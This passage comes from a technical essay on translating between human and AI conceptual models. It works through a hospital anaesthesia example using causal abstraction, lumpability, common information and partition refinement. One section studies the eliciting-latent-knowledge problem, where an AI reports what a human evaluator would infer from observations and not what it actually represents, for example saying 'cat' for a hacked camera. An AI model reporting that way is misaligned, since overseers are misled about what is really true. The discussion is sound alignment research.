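Physics is the obvious candidate for L, since two patients who differ in comfort presumably also differ physically. But the maps are hard to write down. *Laws, Causation and Dynamics at Different Levels* points out that defining a higher-level property in lower-level terms might take a million pages, which for scientific purposes is as bad as having no definition. People may also agree about the physics but disagree about the map. *The Architecture of Inter-Level Representation* (2026) gives the example of chemical bonding, where rival methods of analysis divide the same electron density differently. And some physical states may not fit clearly into people's categories. For example, "comfortable or suffering?" may not have an answer for every possible state of a brain under anaesthetic.

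A simulator avoids some of this difficulty, because its programmers know every state and can compute both maps. But the simulator has to include the distinctions that matter. If its patients have no pain variable, states 2 and 3 become one state, and no function of the simulator's states can reproduce people's categories.

Another candidate for L is the AI's own lower-level states. Lorenz and Tull contrast two uses of causal abstraction. In much of science, the detailed model stands for a true state of affairs that researchers cannot inspect. In research on interpreting AI systems, it is a trained neural network, and researchers can read every number in it and change any of them to see what happens. But a network's internal states describe the network, not the patient. If its activity is identical for states 2 and 3, no function of that activity can separate comfort from suffering. The network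 can therefore serve as L only if its activity differs between the two states, even though the AI's own categories don't separate them.

### When only the observations are shared

The remaining candidate is what both agents observe. In 2021 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described such a setting. People's model has a set S of hidden histories of the world, with a probability for each, and a function O that gives the video each history would produce. The AI's model has a different set of histories, S′, and its own function O′, but the possible videos are the same. Each model now has a function from it to the observations, instead of a function from L to it.

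Christiano wanted the AI to answer questions by translating its hidden states into people's, using some function c from S′ to S. The worry was that it would learn an indirect translation instead. The AI could work out what video its hidden state would produce, and then report what a person would infer from that video:

c*(s′) = P(s | O(s) = O′(s′)).

If someone has hacked a camera to show a cat that isn't there, c translates the AI's state as "hacked camera" and c* translates it as "cat".

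If we improve the hospital AI, we can see what the indirect route loses. Suppose the AI also runs the drug pumps, so it has separate hidden states for 2 and 3 even though both give the same monitor readings. Its row is now 1 / 2 / 3 / 4 / 56. Below, "through L" means that some patient state maps to both categories, and "through readings" means only that both categories can produce the same reading.

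| The AI's state | Compatible through L | Compatible through readings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | comfortable | comfortable |
| 2 | comfortable | comfortable, suffering |
| 3 | suffering | comfortable, suffering |
| 4 | suffering | suffering |
| 5 or 6 | dead | dead |

Each of the AI's states corresponds to one human category through L, so c exists. The readings don't distinguish 2 from 3, although the AI does and people care about the difference. The indirect translation, c*, fills this gap with people's own expectations. If one still patient in 8,000 were awake and in pain (a rough figure based on the audit's rate of accidental awareness), c* would give that patient a 7,999 in 8,000 probability of being comfortable.

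Christiano suspected, without being confident, that training might favour c*, because it needs only the two models and no separate translation between them. A related concern, that correct feedback cannot rule out such an outcome, has firmer support. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) compares an honest AI, which reports the value it considers most probable, with an AI that reports what its evaluator would believe. The paper considers an evaluator who makes no mistakes during training but would make some in other situations. It proves that training may then produce the AI that imitates the evaluator, if the training method depends only on behaviour and does not favour one fully capable AI over another. If the evaluator does make mistakes in training, and the AI can learn their pattern, then every fully capable AI is an imitator.

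The theorem does not show that imitation is likely when the evaluator is right throughout training, and it does not cover methods that reward an AI for what happens inside it. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the AI and its developers use the same variables, so they leave open Christiano's case, in which the two models use different ones. They ask what it would mean for an AI to answer honestly about a variable that has no counterpart in its model.

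Christiano's setting also optimistically assumes that the function c gives every AI state exactly one human state. This is possible only if the AI's model is at least as fine-grained as the human one. The original hospital AI's model is too coarse. Its "still" column has two filled cells, so the best available translation of "still" is a pair of probabilities.

One remedy Christiano considered was to treat both models as derived from an unobserved real world, and to translate between them through that world instead of through the video. This is the construction with L, which he did not see how to turn into an algorithm.

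### Whether it matters that nobody has access to L

Nobody can list the states of the real world, so nobody can fill in the compatibility table. One reply to this objection is that L only has to exist, and its existence is easy to show. List notes that a hypothetical lowest level can be added beneath any collection of levels, though it may be only a mathematical construct. For a wide class of models, Pachl and Sánchez Terraf prove that if two models can both be simplified to a common third model, with the transition probabilities preserved, then some more detailed model simplifies to each of them. Its states are pairs, one state from each model, that match in the common simplification.

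This reply proves too little. People's three categories and the AI's four form a table of twelve cells. Whichever cells we fill, as long as no row or column is left empty, some L produces that table, because we can let each filled cell be a state of L. So we can't infer from the existence of a shared system alone whether "still" includes anyone who is suffering. For that we need evidence about patients that shows which cells are empty.

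The existence of L is more useful when combined with data. *Formal Error Bounds for the State Space Reduction of Markov Chains* (2024) cites a theorem that a partition is lumpable exactly when its blocks obey the same transition probabilities whatever the starting distribution over the detailed states. Staff could apply this without knowing L. They could compare the proportion of "still" patients who thrash on a ward at night, where nobody is giving the paralysing drug, with the proportion who thrash in an operating theatre when the drug is stopped. If the proportions really differ, the AI's grouping is not lumpable, whatever the underlying states are. Equal proportions would prove less, since the two groups might happen to contain the same mixture of states. *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (2025) likewise shows how to draw causal conclusions about simplified variables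 from data when the true detailed model is unobserved.

Wentworth and Lorell need even less. They consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observations but explain them with different hidden variables. Once either agent's hidden variable is known, one observation must give no further information about the other. They prove that Alice can be sure her variable is a function of Bob's, whatever his is, exactly when either observation alone determines hers. The temperature of a gas nearly meets this condition, because a sample from either end of the container gives almost the same temperature. The theorem also has a version for such approximate cases.

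The proof that the condition is necessary is short. Bob can use the first observation itself as his hidden variable, since it trivially accounts for its own connection with the second. Alice's variable must then be a function of the first observation. By the same argument, it must also be a function of the second.

In the hospital example, suppose the first observation is the monitor reading and the second is what patients say afterwards, if they can. Even if the later report always revealed who had suffered, the reading would not, because a patient whose reading is "still" may or may not be suffering. So people have no guarantee that they can recover "suffering" from every model that predicts both observations correctly. They cannot recover it from the original hospital AI's model, because its hidden state is just the monitor reading.

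## What two models have in common: the common coarsening

The hospital AI's categories cannot express "suffering", but they share some distinctions with people's categories. For example, either the AI's category for a patient or the human one is enough to tell whether the patient is dead. The common coarsening, the finest partition that both models refine, contains all these shared distinctions.

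### Following the chains

To find the common coarsening, we link every human category to every AI category that overlaps it, then merge all the categories that are linked directly or indirectly. "Comfortable" overlaps "active" and "still". "Still" also overlaps "suffering", which overlaps "agitated". These five categories form one group, covering states 1 to 4. "Dead" and "no pulse" overlap only each other and form a second group, covering states 5 and 6. The common coarsening of 12 / 34 / 56 and 1 / 23 / 4 / 56 is therefore 1234 / 56, which separates the living from the dead.

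No finer partition would do, because overlapping categories share a state and so have to stay together, as the linked planets and stars did.

The procedure takes little compute. *An information theoretic condition for perfect reconstruction* (Delsol, Rioul and colleagues, 2023) treats the categories of both models as points and draws a line between two points whenever both categories can occur together. A standard search then finds the connected groups in time that grows with the square of the number of categories. The hard part is filling in the table of which categories can occur together.

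The common coarsening can be useful when most boundaries line up. *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond* (Karakasis and Saad, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of two camera systems from different manufacturers watching the same road junction. One system labels an object "car" where the other labels it "sedan" or "SUV". Both sets of labels can be translated into "light vehicle", "heavy vehicle" and "person", and no finer set works for both. In the planets example, a single chain of overlaps connected the Earth to Sirius, so no distinctions remained. A few overlaps in the wrong places can remove more distinctions than many differences in detail.

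### Predicting with the shared categories

If both partitions are lumpable for some action, so is their common coarsening. To prove this, take any block C of the common coarsening, and let f(s) be the probability that the action moves state s into C.

1. C is a union of the first model's blocks. Since the first partition is lumpable, all states in one of its blocks have the same probability of moving into each of those blocks. Adding these probabilities up, f is constant on each block of the first partition.
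2. C is also a union of the second model's blocks, so f is constant on each of those too.
3. Overlapping blocks share a state, so f keeps the same value along a whole chain. It is therefore constant on each block of the common coarsening, which is what lumpability requires.

The converse does not hold, because two models can each fail to predict their own categories and still share coarser categories that work. On the hospital ward, people's grouping and the AI's each fail for one of the three actions, but the division into living and dead works for all three. The guarantee is useless when the common coarsening puts every case in a single block and so distinguishes nothing.

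In a structural causal model, each state is a combination of values of separate variables, but the blocks of a common coarsening may not have this form. Suppose a nurse records whether a patient is in ward A or ward B and whether the patient is in pain, while a machine records the ward and whether the patient is moving. On ward A, patients move exactly when they are in pain. On ward B, any combination of pain and movement can occur. The common coarsening then has three blocks: ward A with pain, ward A without pain, and ward B.

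Two variables that each take at least two values have at least four combinations, so three blocks cannot be all of them. We can still treat the blocks as the values of one variable, but "pain" is no longer a variable that someone could set independently of the ward. Two models made of separate causes and effects can therefore have a common coarsening that has no separate causes and effects.

### What two people can know that they both know

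Robert Aumann used the same construction in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976) to define common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge between two people if both know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end. Aumann represented what each person can learn as a partition of the possible states. An event is common knowledge exactly when it includes the whole block of the common coarsening that contains the true state.

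Suppose a nurse learns only the human category of a patient and a technician learns only the AI's category. Each knows how the other's categories work. The patient is in state 3, in pain but paralysed, so the nurse learns "suffering" and the technician learns "still". Both can rule out state 1, in which the patient is awake and comfortable. But the technician can't rule out state 2, in which the nurse would have learned only "comfortable" and could not rule out state 1. So the technician does not know that the nurse has ruled out state 1. The only common knowledge is that the patient is alive, and whatever follows from that.

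In Aumann's best-known result, two people start from the same probabilities and then learn different things. If their new probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal. The proof resembles the one for lumpability. The nurse's probability must be the same number, q, in each of the nurse's categories within the shared block, so the probability given the whole block is also q. By the same reasoning, the technician's probability must equal the probability given the whole block, which is q.

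In state 3, the nurse gives "suffering" a probability of 1 and the technician gives it one half. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because neither number is common knowledge. If the nurse announced hers, the technician would learn that the patient was suffering and raise his own to 1. To learn this, he must know how the nurse's categories relate to the patient's possible states. Aumann's model assumes that each side knows this about the other, which is a strong assumption for a person and a trained network whose categories nobody has listed.

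### Counting the shared bits

Peter Gács and János Körner arrived at the common coarsening from information theory in 1973. Their common information is the largest entropy of any variable that can be computed exactly from X alone and also from Y alone:

K(X; Y) = max H(W), where W = f(X) = g(Y).

Karakasis and Saad explain that the best W identifies the block of the common coarsening. In the hospital, W is "alive" with probability two thirds and "dead" with probability one third, so the common information is 0.918 bits.

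Mutual information is a more inclusive measure of what two models share. It is the average amount by which learning one variable reduces uncertainty about the other: I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y). For the hospital categories, that is 1.585 − 0.333 = 1.252 bits.

The difference between the two measures is also 0.333 bits, which here happens to equal H(X | Y). It is the information that the AI's category gives about living patients' comfort. The category gives one bit for the half of living patients who are not "still" and nothing for the rest. Two thirds of all patients are alive, so the average over all patients is a third of a bit. This information is useful to someone who sees the AI's category, but it isn't a shared category, because the nurse cannot tell which of the AI's categories a suffering patient is in.

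Common information never exceeds mutual information, and the two are equal only when the variables are independent given the common block. In *Common information revisited*, Razenshteyn (2011) describes mutual information as how much easier it is to send one message when both sides already know another, whereas common information requires a third message that can be easily extracted from either of the first two.

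Collecting more data does not close the gap. Suppose the nurse and the technician go through the same long list of patients, and each compresses their own records into a code. They want their codes to match but will accept some fixed probability of a mismatch. *Common Information, Noise Stability, and Their Extensions* (2022) reports that Gács and Körner proved that, for any accepted mismatch probability below 1, the number of matching bits per item cannot exceed the common information in the long run. For this hospital, the limit is 0.918 bits per patient.

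### One loose sensor

Now suppose a sensor sometimes comes loose, so that one comfortable patient in 1,000 registers as "no pulse". "Comfortable" then overlaps "no pulse", which overlaps "dead", and the two groups become one. The common coarsening is a single block:

| | Sensor always attached | Loose for 1 comfortable patient in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Common coarsening | living / dead | everything in one block |
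| Common information | 0.918 bits | 0 bits |
| Mutual information | 1.252 bits | 1.248 bits |

The collapse would be just as complete if the sensor came loose in only one patient in a billion. *Common Reconstructions in the Successive Refinement Problem with Receiver Side Information* (2016) points out that the common part depends only on which pairs of values can occur together, although the probabilities of the groups determine its entropy. A rare pair therefore links two categories just as a frequent one does. *Some new insights into information decomposition in complex systems* (2015) gives an example in which the common information falls from 1 bit to 0 with any noise at all.

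This is a serious problem for applying the exact definition to trained AI systems, which usually work from noisy inputs. Two measurements with a joint bell-curve distribution and a correlation of 0.99 have 2.8 bits of mutual information but no common information. Karakasis and Saad say the same is true of most distributions of practical interest. If the exact common coarsening of two real models is a single block, that may only mean that the dataset was large enough to include a few rare errors.

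A simple fix is to look for functions of the two variables that nearly always agree. The maximal correlation of X and Y is the highest correlation that any numerical function of X can have with any numerical function of Y. Hans Witsenhausen proved that, when at least one variable has finitely many values, the common information is above zero exactly when the maximal correlation is 1. With the loose sensor, "dead" and "no pulse" still have a correlation of 0.999, so by this measure the models almost share a category.

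Salamatian and colleagues, whose work Karakasis and Saad describe, instead allow a little uncertainty. They accept a function f of one variable, X, if the uncertainty about f(X) that remains once the other variable, Y, is known, written H(f(X) | Y), is at most some tolerance. With the loose sensor, the AI's category leaves 0.004 bits of uncertainty about whether the patient is alive, so a tolerance of 0.01 bits restores the division into living and dead.

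Someone still has to choose the tolerance. At 0.34 bits, all three human categories would pass, including "suffering", even though the AI's model still groups the paralysed patient with the sleeping one. A single average cannot show whether the remaining uncertainty comes from rare, harmless errors or is concentrated in a group of patients who matter.

Kleinman and colleagues let W be random. They require only that X and Y give the same probabilities for W whenever the two values can occur together. Applied exactly, this requirement doesn't help with the loose sensor, because probabilities that match along every link must be the same along the whole chain, and W again reveals nothing beyond the block. Their training method does help. They train a neural network with a penalty for mismatched probabilities, so a mismatch that occurs once in 1,000 cases adds little to the training loss. The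 size of the penalty then plays the same role as the tolerance.

Aaron Wyner's 1975 definition of common information drops the requirement that each side can compute the shared variable. Wyner looked for the simplest variable that accounts for all the dependence between X and Y, as the hidden variables do in Wentworth and Lorell's theorem. Karakasis and Saad give the example of two microphones recording one speaker. The recordings resemble each other because they share a voice, but noise makes it impossible to recover the voice exactly from either one. Wyner's definition handles noise well, but it doesn't identify categories that the two models share, because neither model needs to have a category for the hidden variable.

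### Passing causal knowledge through a shared abstraction

So far, the two models have shared only categories. *The Relativity of Causal Knowledge* (D'Acunto and Battiloro, 2025) proposes a way for agents with different structural causal models to share knowledge of causes. Two agents can communicate if their models have a common abstraction, which the paper calls a backbone. The backbone must meet the earlier requirement that intervening and simplifying give the same result in either order.

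In one example, the first agent's model is a chain of three variables, X → Z → Y, and the second agent's is a chain of four, P → W → T → L. Both simplify to U → M. To send a finding, the first agent translates its probabilities for X, Z and Y into probabilities for U and M. The second agent translates those into probabilities for its own four variables. The second agent can receive results from interventions as well as passive observations, as long as they concern U and M.

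The message leaves out everything the backbone cannot represent. Many distributions over P, W, T and L are consistent with the same message about U and M, so the receiver has to fill in the missing detail itself, and D'Acunto and Battiloro do not guarantee that what it fills in will match what the sender knew. They argue that sending the full model would not help, because a receiver cannot use probabilities for variables it doesn't have. Any method of communication would therefore need a translation step.

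In the hospital, a backbone that distinguished only the living from the dead could express the finding that stopping the paralysing drug kills nobody, but not the finding that stopping it leaves the pain unchanged.

A backbone is less demanding than a common coarsening in one respect, because the two models must simplify to the same abstract model but need not agree case by case. Two nurses on different wards could each have a model in which a drug stops patients moving, and both models would simplify to the same two variables. Yet neither nurse could learn anything about the other's patient by observing their own. Even when agents describe the same system, their probabilities may conflict once mapped to the backbone, and D'Acunto and Battiloro treat agreement between them as a separate condition.

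The agents also need to find a backbone. *Operationalising Relative Causal Knowledge* (Russo and Somers, 2026) shows that their separate findings may not determine one. The paper's example uses two American estimates. A year with a teacher one standard deviation better than average raises adult earnings by about 1.3%, and a childhood year in a county one standard deviation better raises them by about 0.5%. Even if both estimates are correct, they don't show whether good teachers help most in bad neighbourhoods, most in good ones, or equally everywhere.

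Russo and Somers prove that, under fairly weak conditions, infinitely many backbones fit the same pair of findings but give different results when both causes change at once. If the two effects add up, and each agent reports how the outcome responds to its own cause, those reports determine the average response to any joint change. Eighteen years in a county one standard deviation worse would then lower earnings by about 9%, and about seven years of teaching one standard deviation better would offset the loss. This additive backbone contains more than a common coarsening would, because it gives the combined effect of both causes, which neither agent could work out alone.

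### Messages along a chain

Agents without a common backbone can still communicate through intermediaries, but each intermediary filters the message again. In an example from D'Acunto and Battiloro, agents A and B share a variable, X, which summarises two of A's variables and the first three of B's five. B and a third agent, C, share another variable, Y, which summarises the last three of B's variables and two of C's. Only B's third variable contributes to both summaries, so all information about A must pass through it to reach C.

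As a numerical example, suppose each of B's variables has weight 1/√3 in the summaries it belongs to, and B uses the same weights to translate a message back into its own variables. If A sends the value 1 for X, B represents it as 1/√3 in each of its first three variables. Only the third counts towards Y, again with weight 1/√3, so the value for Y is 1/3. Variances are multiplied by the square of this, 1/9, so a variance of 9 in A's report becomes a variance of 1 in Y. If the two summaries had none of B's variables in common, nothing about A would reach C.

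What two people can communicate therefore depends on the channel between them as well as on their models. Suppose two nurses both use people's three categories. If they talk directly, they can tell each other whether a patient is comfortable, suffering or dead. But if they can communicate only through a register that records whether a body has left the ward (the row 12345 / 6), they can't convey any of these distinctions exactly, even though their models are identical. "Dead" overlaps both of the register's categories, so the common coarsening of the nurses' model and the register is a single block.

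In a network, messages can also travel back and change the sender's model. In *Networks of Causal Abstractions*, D'Acunto, Di Lorenzo and Barbarossa (2025) study networks in which a link joins two models only if one is an abstraction of the other. Each agent repeatedly mixes its probabilities with those it receives from its neighbours. Under certain conditions, the agents' probabilities converge until every linked pair agrees.

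One of their examples includes a pair of cross-cutting models. A detailed model has three variables, v₁, v₂ and v₃, and two simpler models each keep two quantities:

| Model | First quantity | Second quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed | all three variables | |
| First simple model | v₂ | 0.83v₁ + 0.56v₃ |
| Second simple model | v₁ | 0.29v₂ + 0.96v₃ |

Neither simple model is an abstraction of the other, so information passes between them only through the detailed one. After 100 rounds, the three models agree, but in only one dimension. Algebra shows that this dimension is 1.42v₁ + 0.29v₂ + 0.96v₃, the only weighted sum, up to scale, that both simple models can compute. It is the counterpart of a common coarsening for models that allow only weighted sums. The detailed model began with three dimensions of variation and also ends up with one.

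D'Acunto and colleagues prove that agreement can keep every dimension of the coarsest model if and only if that model can be reached from each of the others by a series of abstractions, as it can when the models are nested. When two models cut across each other, agreement keeps only what their quantities have in common, which may be nothing.

They tested their algorithm on an easier case in finance, simulating five trading agents that invest in American industry portfolios at two levels of detail. The algorithm recovered the network of abstractions without error, but the coarsest agent's model was an abstraction of all the others, and the agents already agreed at the start. The algorithm also handles only linear abstractions and is not designed for models with many variables, so it could not yet be applied to the internal variables of a large neural network.

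## Keeping every distinction: the common refinement

The common coarsening of the two hospital models separates only the living from the dead, so it doesn't help anyone who wants to prevent suffering. The opposite choice is to keep every distinction in either model. This gives the common refinement, the coarsest partition that refines both models. It is easy to build and always contains people's categories. But even if both models predict their own categories perfectly, their common refinement may not predict its own, and repairing it can require distinctions that neither model had.

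### Intersecting the categories

We build the common refinement by pairing each human category with each AI category and collecting the states that belong to both. Groote and colleagues define it as the set of these intersections, excluding empty ones. Two states are in the same intersection only if both models group them together.

In the hospital example, these blocks are the filled cells of the compatibility table. "Comfortable" splits into active and still patients, "suffering" splits into still and agitated patients, and "dead" stays whole. The common refinement of 12 / 34 / 56 and 1 / 23 / 4 / 56 is therefore 1 / 2 / 3 / 4 / 56, which has every wall that appears in either row.

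Four of the five blocks each have probability 1/6 and the fifth has probability 1/3, so the entropy is 2.252 bits. This equals the entropy of people's categories, 1.585 bits, plus the 0.667 bits of uncertainty that remain about the AI's category once the human one is known.

This joint model's five blocks are lumpable for all three actions on the ward, meaning that the present block alone determines the probabilities of the next. People's grouping and the AI's each fail this condition for one of the three actions. The five blocks also let us state the goal of preventing suffering exactly.

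The obvious drawback of the common refinement is its size. If one model has m categories and another has n, their common refinement can have up to m × n blocks, and it reaches that maximum when every category of one can occur with every category of the other. The common refinement of the hospital models has five blocks out of a possible twelve because most combinations never occur. The two models that count black pixels in different halves of a 100 × 100 grid have 5,001 categories each, and their common refinement has 18,757,501 blocks, about three quarters of the maximum. Each additional model multiplies the maximum by its number of categories, so twenty models with two categories each could produce over a million blocks.

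### Two working models, one broken combination

The common refinement does not always predict as well as the two models do, even though it keeps everything they contain. One example is a system with six states: s, t, 00, 01, 10 and 11. It starts in s or t, moves once, and then stays where it is.

| Start | to 00 | to 01 | to 10 | to 11 | First digit is 0 | Second digit is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
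| s | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| t | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

One model records only the first digit, and the other records only the second. Both merge s and t into a single starting state. The first model has the blocks {s, t}, {00, 01} and {10, 11}, and the second has the blocks {s, t}, {00, 10} and {01, 11}. Both are lumpable, because each digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 from either starting state.

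Their common refinement has five blocks: {s, t} and each of the four end states on its own. It merges s and t because both models do, but it separates 00 from 01, and s can lead to 00 but t cannot. The current block therefore no longer determines the probabilities of the next one, so the refinement is not lumpable.

The joint model can't predict whether the two digits will match, because it doesn't distinguish s, from which they always match, from t, from which they never do. If s and t are equally common, someone who knows only that the system is in {s, t} has 2 bits of uncertainty about the end state, and learning which state it is in would reduce this to 1 bit. It would not help predict either digit by itself, which is why each model could omit the distinction.

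This could matter in a hospital. Suppose the digits record whether a patient receives each of two drugs, which are safe separately but dangerous together. A nurse's model covers the first drug and an AI's model covers the second. In state s, the hospital's ordering system gives each patient both drugs or neither. In state t, it gives each patient exactly one. The nurse and the AI each correctly forecast a probability of one half for their own drug. Together they can recognise a patient who has received both drugs, but they cannot correctly forecast the risk of this happening. That risk is one half in s and zero in t, and a joint model that merges s and t can at best give the average.

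The same problem arises in the study of networks. *Commutative Monoid Formalism for Weighted Coupled Cell Networks and Invariant Synchrony Patterns* (2021) calls a partition of a network's interacting cells balanced if any two cells in the same block receive the same total input from each block. It proves that the common coarsening of two balanced partitions is balanced, and notes that their common refinement need not be. *State aggregations in Markov chains and block models of networks* (2020) explains that such results carry over to Markov chains because lumpability is the same algebraic condition, with transition probabilities in place of connection strengths.

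*Software in the natural world* contradicts this. It considers groupings that predict their own future as well as the full detail would, and states that they form a sublattice of all groupings, which would make the common refinement of any two another such grouping. The s-and-t example is a counterexample, and it remains one if every end state leads back to s or t with equal chance, so that the system never comes to rest. The statement does hold for common coarsenings.

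Symmetry also shows what goes wrong. In *Symmetries at the origin of hierarchical emergence*, Rosas (2025) considers rearrangements of a system's states that leave all its transition probabilities unchanged. If we group the states that such rearrangements turn into one another, the groups are lumpable. In the example, swapping s with t leaves the probabilities unchanged if we also flip the second digit everywhere, and grouping the states by this symmetry gives the first-digit model. Swapping s with t while flipping the first digit gives the second-digit model. But the joint model keeps both digits, and swapping s with t while both digits stay fixed would change the probabilities.

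### Why certainty removes the problem

The common refinement of two lumpable partitions is always lumpable if the system is deterministic, meaning that each state has exactly one successor for each action. Suppose two states, x and y, share a block in both models. Since both models are lumpable, the states' successors under any given action also share a block in both models, and therefore in the common refinement. *Assisted Problem Solving and Decompositions of Finite Automata* (2007) states the corresponding result for finite automata, which are simple deterministic machines. The workable partitions of such a machine form a sublattice of all partitions.

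The argument fails when chance is involved, because the probabilities of two events don't determine how often they happen together. If the first digit is certain to be 0 and the second is certain to be 1, the end state must be 01. But if each digit is 0 half the time, they could match always, never, or any fraction of the time in between.

Describing the world in enough detail to remove the chance doesn't solve the problem. Suppose we split s into two states, one leading to 00 and one to 11, and split t in the same way. The system is now deterministic, but the digit models no longer pass the test, because some states in their starting block lead to a first digit of 0 and others to 1, and likewise for the second digit. Any lumpable model of a deterministic system must predict with certainty, so the guarantee doesn't cover models that give probabilities, as most human and AI models of patients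 do.

### Splitting blocks until the model works

We can repair a partition that is not lumpable with a procedure called partition refinement:

1. Start with the partition whose distinctions you want to keep, such as the common refinement.
2. For each state, list its total probability of moving into each current block. If there are several actions, make a list for each action.
3. Split every block so that states stay together only if all their lists are the same.
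4. If any block has split, go back to step 2 and use the new blocks. Otherwise stop.

In the s-and-t example, the first round compares the lists for s and t. With the blocks in the order {s, t}, 00, 01, 10, 11, the list for s is (0, ½, 0, 0, ½) and the list for t is (0, 0, ½, ½, 0). They differ, so {s, t} splits. Every block now contains a single state, so the second round splits nothing. The repaired model has six blocks and is identical to the shared system.

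The procedure never makes an unnecessary split. Suppose two states have different total probabilities of moving into some block. However later rounds divide that block, the two states will differ on at least one of the parts, because equal probabilities for every part would add up to equal totals. So no lumpable refinement of the current partition can keep these states together. The result is the coarsest lumpable partition that keeps all the distinctions we started with. *Model Reduction Techniques for Computing Approximately Optimal Solutions for Markov Decision Processes* (2013), which applies the method to systems with actions, adds that the order of the splits makes no difference.

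*An in-reachability based classification of invariant synchrony patterns* (2023) shows in another way that a single best repair exists. At least one lumpable refinement always exists, because the partition into single states is lumpable. If there are several, their common coarsening is also lumpable and still keeps every distinction we wanted. This common coarsening is the best repair because it is coarser than any of the others.

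Instead of the common refinement, we could start with people's categories alone, which on the hospital ward are 12 / 34 / 56. The pump moves state 4 to "comfortable" but leaves state 3 in "suffering", so we have to split "suffering". The result, 12 / 3 / 4 / 56, works for all three actions. It has one block fewer than the common refinement because we can predict who will suffer without knowing whether a comfortable patient is awake. If the aim is to protect what people care about, this smaller model may be better.

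Suppose we start with the AI's categories, 1 / 23 / 4 / 56. When staff stop the paralysing drug, state 2 stays "still" and state 3 becomes "agitated", so "still" splits and we get 1 / 2 / 3 / 4 / 56, which is the common refinement. An AI that had to predict the effect of stopping the drug would therefore need to distinguish the sleeping patient from the suffering one, even if nobody had labelled any patient as suffering. It could learn to do this only if its inputs contained some sign of the difference. The split also depends on staff having an action that exposes the pain.

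### How long this takes and how large the result can be

The version in *Commutative Monoid Formalism* takes at most as many rounds as there are states, and its worst-case running time grows with the cube of the number of states. *Efficient and Modular Coalgebraic Partition Refinement* (Wissmann, Dorsch and colleagues, 2020) gives a faster general algorithm whose running time grows as (m + n) log n, where n is the number of states and m is the number of possible transitions.

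The logarithm comes from an idea that John Hopcroft published in 1971. When a block splits, the algorithm can leave the largest part in place and continue working with the smaller ones. Each smaller part has at most half the states of the old block, so a state can end up in a smaller part at most log₂ n times, or about 20 times in a system of a million states. Groote and colleagues prove that no method based on splitting blocks can improve on this growth rate in the worst case, even for deterministic systems with only two actions.

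An ordinary computer could easily run the algorithm on a million states with ten transitions each. But the number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables. The grid of black and white pixels has 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible states, a number with 3,011 digits, so no computer could list them. The algorithm is fast only relative to the length of this list, which is too long to write down for most real systems.

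The result can also be far larger than the two original models. For example, we can replace s and t with 1,000 starting states, in which the chance that the digits match is 0.1%, 0.2% and so on up to 100%. Each digit is still equally likely to be 0 or 1 from every starting state, so both digit models remain lumpable with three blocks each, and their common refinement still has five. But no two starting states give the same probabilities for the four end states, so partition refinement separates all 1,000. The repaired model therefore has 1,004 blocks, one for each state of the shared system. We could add any number of starting states without enlarging either digit model, so the sizes of two models don't limit how large a working joint model may have to be.

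Splits can also spread backwards in time. Suppose the hospital's ordering system settles on s or t an hour before it gives the drugs, with a separate state for each minute of waiting. Neither model distinguishes the two countdowns. The first round separates s from t. The second round separates the two states a minute earlier, since they now lead to different blocks, and later rounds continue back to the start of the hour. The joint model has to keep the distinction for the whole hour, even though it affects no one until the end.

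When probabilities are estimated from data, the exact method usually splits too much, because two estimates are rarely identical. *Model Reduction Techniques* therefore allows states to share a block if their probabilities of moving into each block differ by no more than some tolerance. In the example with 1,000 starting states, a tolerance of 0.05 lets us group states whose chances of matching differ by up to 10 percentage points. Ten groups are enough, and the joint model shrinks from 1,004 blocks to 14.

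With a tolerance, the answer is no longer unique. The first state can be close enough to the second, and the second to the third, while the first and third are too far apart, so we have to choose how to group them. *Formal Error Bounds for the State Space Reduction of Markov Chains* gives a similar algorithm for a related condition, which concerns the probabilities of arriving in a state instead of leaving it. That algorithm does not always find the smallest partition, although it did well in experiments. A tolerance also does not help much when the missing distinction is large. In the original example, the probabilities for s and t differ by one half, so any smaller tolerance still separates them.

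### Distinctions that neither side had

Intersecting two sets of categories produces new categories, such as "received both drugs", but every boundary in them comes from one of the two models, so the intersection can't separate s from t if neither model does. Even if people and an AI combine all their distinctions, they may still be unable to predict the combinations they can now describe.

This limits what we can achieve by adding human labels to an AI's model, because the labels bring in distinctions that people already draw. In the drug example, even if the nurse labelled every patient correctly, the AI would still have no label for the state of the ordering system. How we train the AI could matter more. Distinguishing s from t doesn't help it forecast each drug separately, but removes one bit of uncertainty when it forecasts both together. Training it on the joint forecast would therefore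 favour learning the distinction, provided its inputs reveal which state the system is in.

The nurse and the AI could at least discover that something was missing by comparing wards, as staff could do to test the AI's "still" category. If one ward's ordering system is usually in state s and another's is usually in state t, the nurse's records would look the same on both wards, and so would the AI's. They would have to match their records patient by patient to find that patients on the first ward often received both drugs and those on the second seldom did. If every ward had the same mixture of s and t, the five-block model would give correct average risks until the mixture changed on some ward.

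Finding the missing distinction is harder than noticing that it is missing. Partition refinement separates s from t because we gave it the transition probabilities of every state in the shared system. The nurse and the AI have only their records, so someone would have to examine the ordering system itself to identify the at-risk patients before they receive the drugs.

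## Joining two models without the system beneath them

To repair the joint drug model, we had to know the shared system. Usually nobody does, and anyone combining people's model with an AI's has only the two models and some idea of how their variables overlap. Statisticians call this the marginal problem. Given probability distributions over different but overlapping sets of variables, they ask whether any joint distribution over all the variables agrees with each of them, and whether there is only one (Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2022, *Causal Inference Through the Structural Causal Marginal Problem*).

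Two models that agree on their overlap always have at least one joint distribution consistent with both, and usually many. These distributions can differ on the things people care about most.

### One shared fact about the patients

Suppose a hospital knows how often each human category occurs and how often each AI category occurs. Somebody has also established that "dead" and "no pulse" always go together. But nobody has ever recorded both categories for the same living patient, so six cells of the joint table are unknown:

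| | active | still | agitated | no pulse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **comfortable** | ? | ? | ? | 0 | 1/3 |
| **suffering** | ? | ? | ? | 0 | 1/3 |
| **dead** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| **Total** | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1 |

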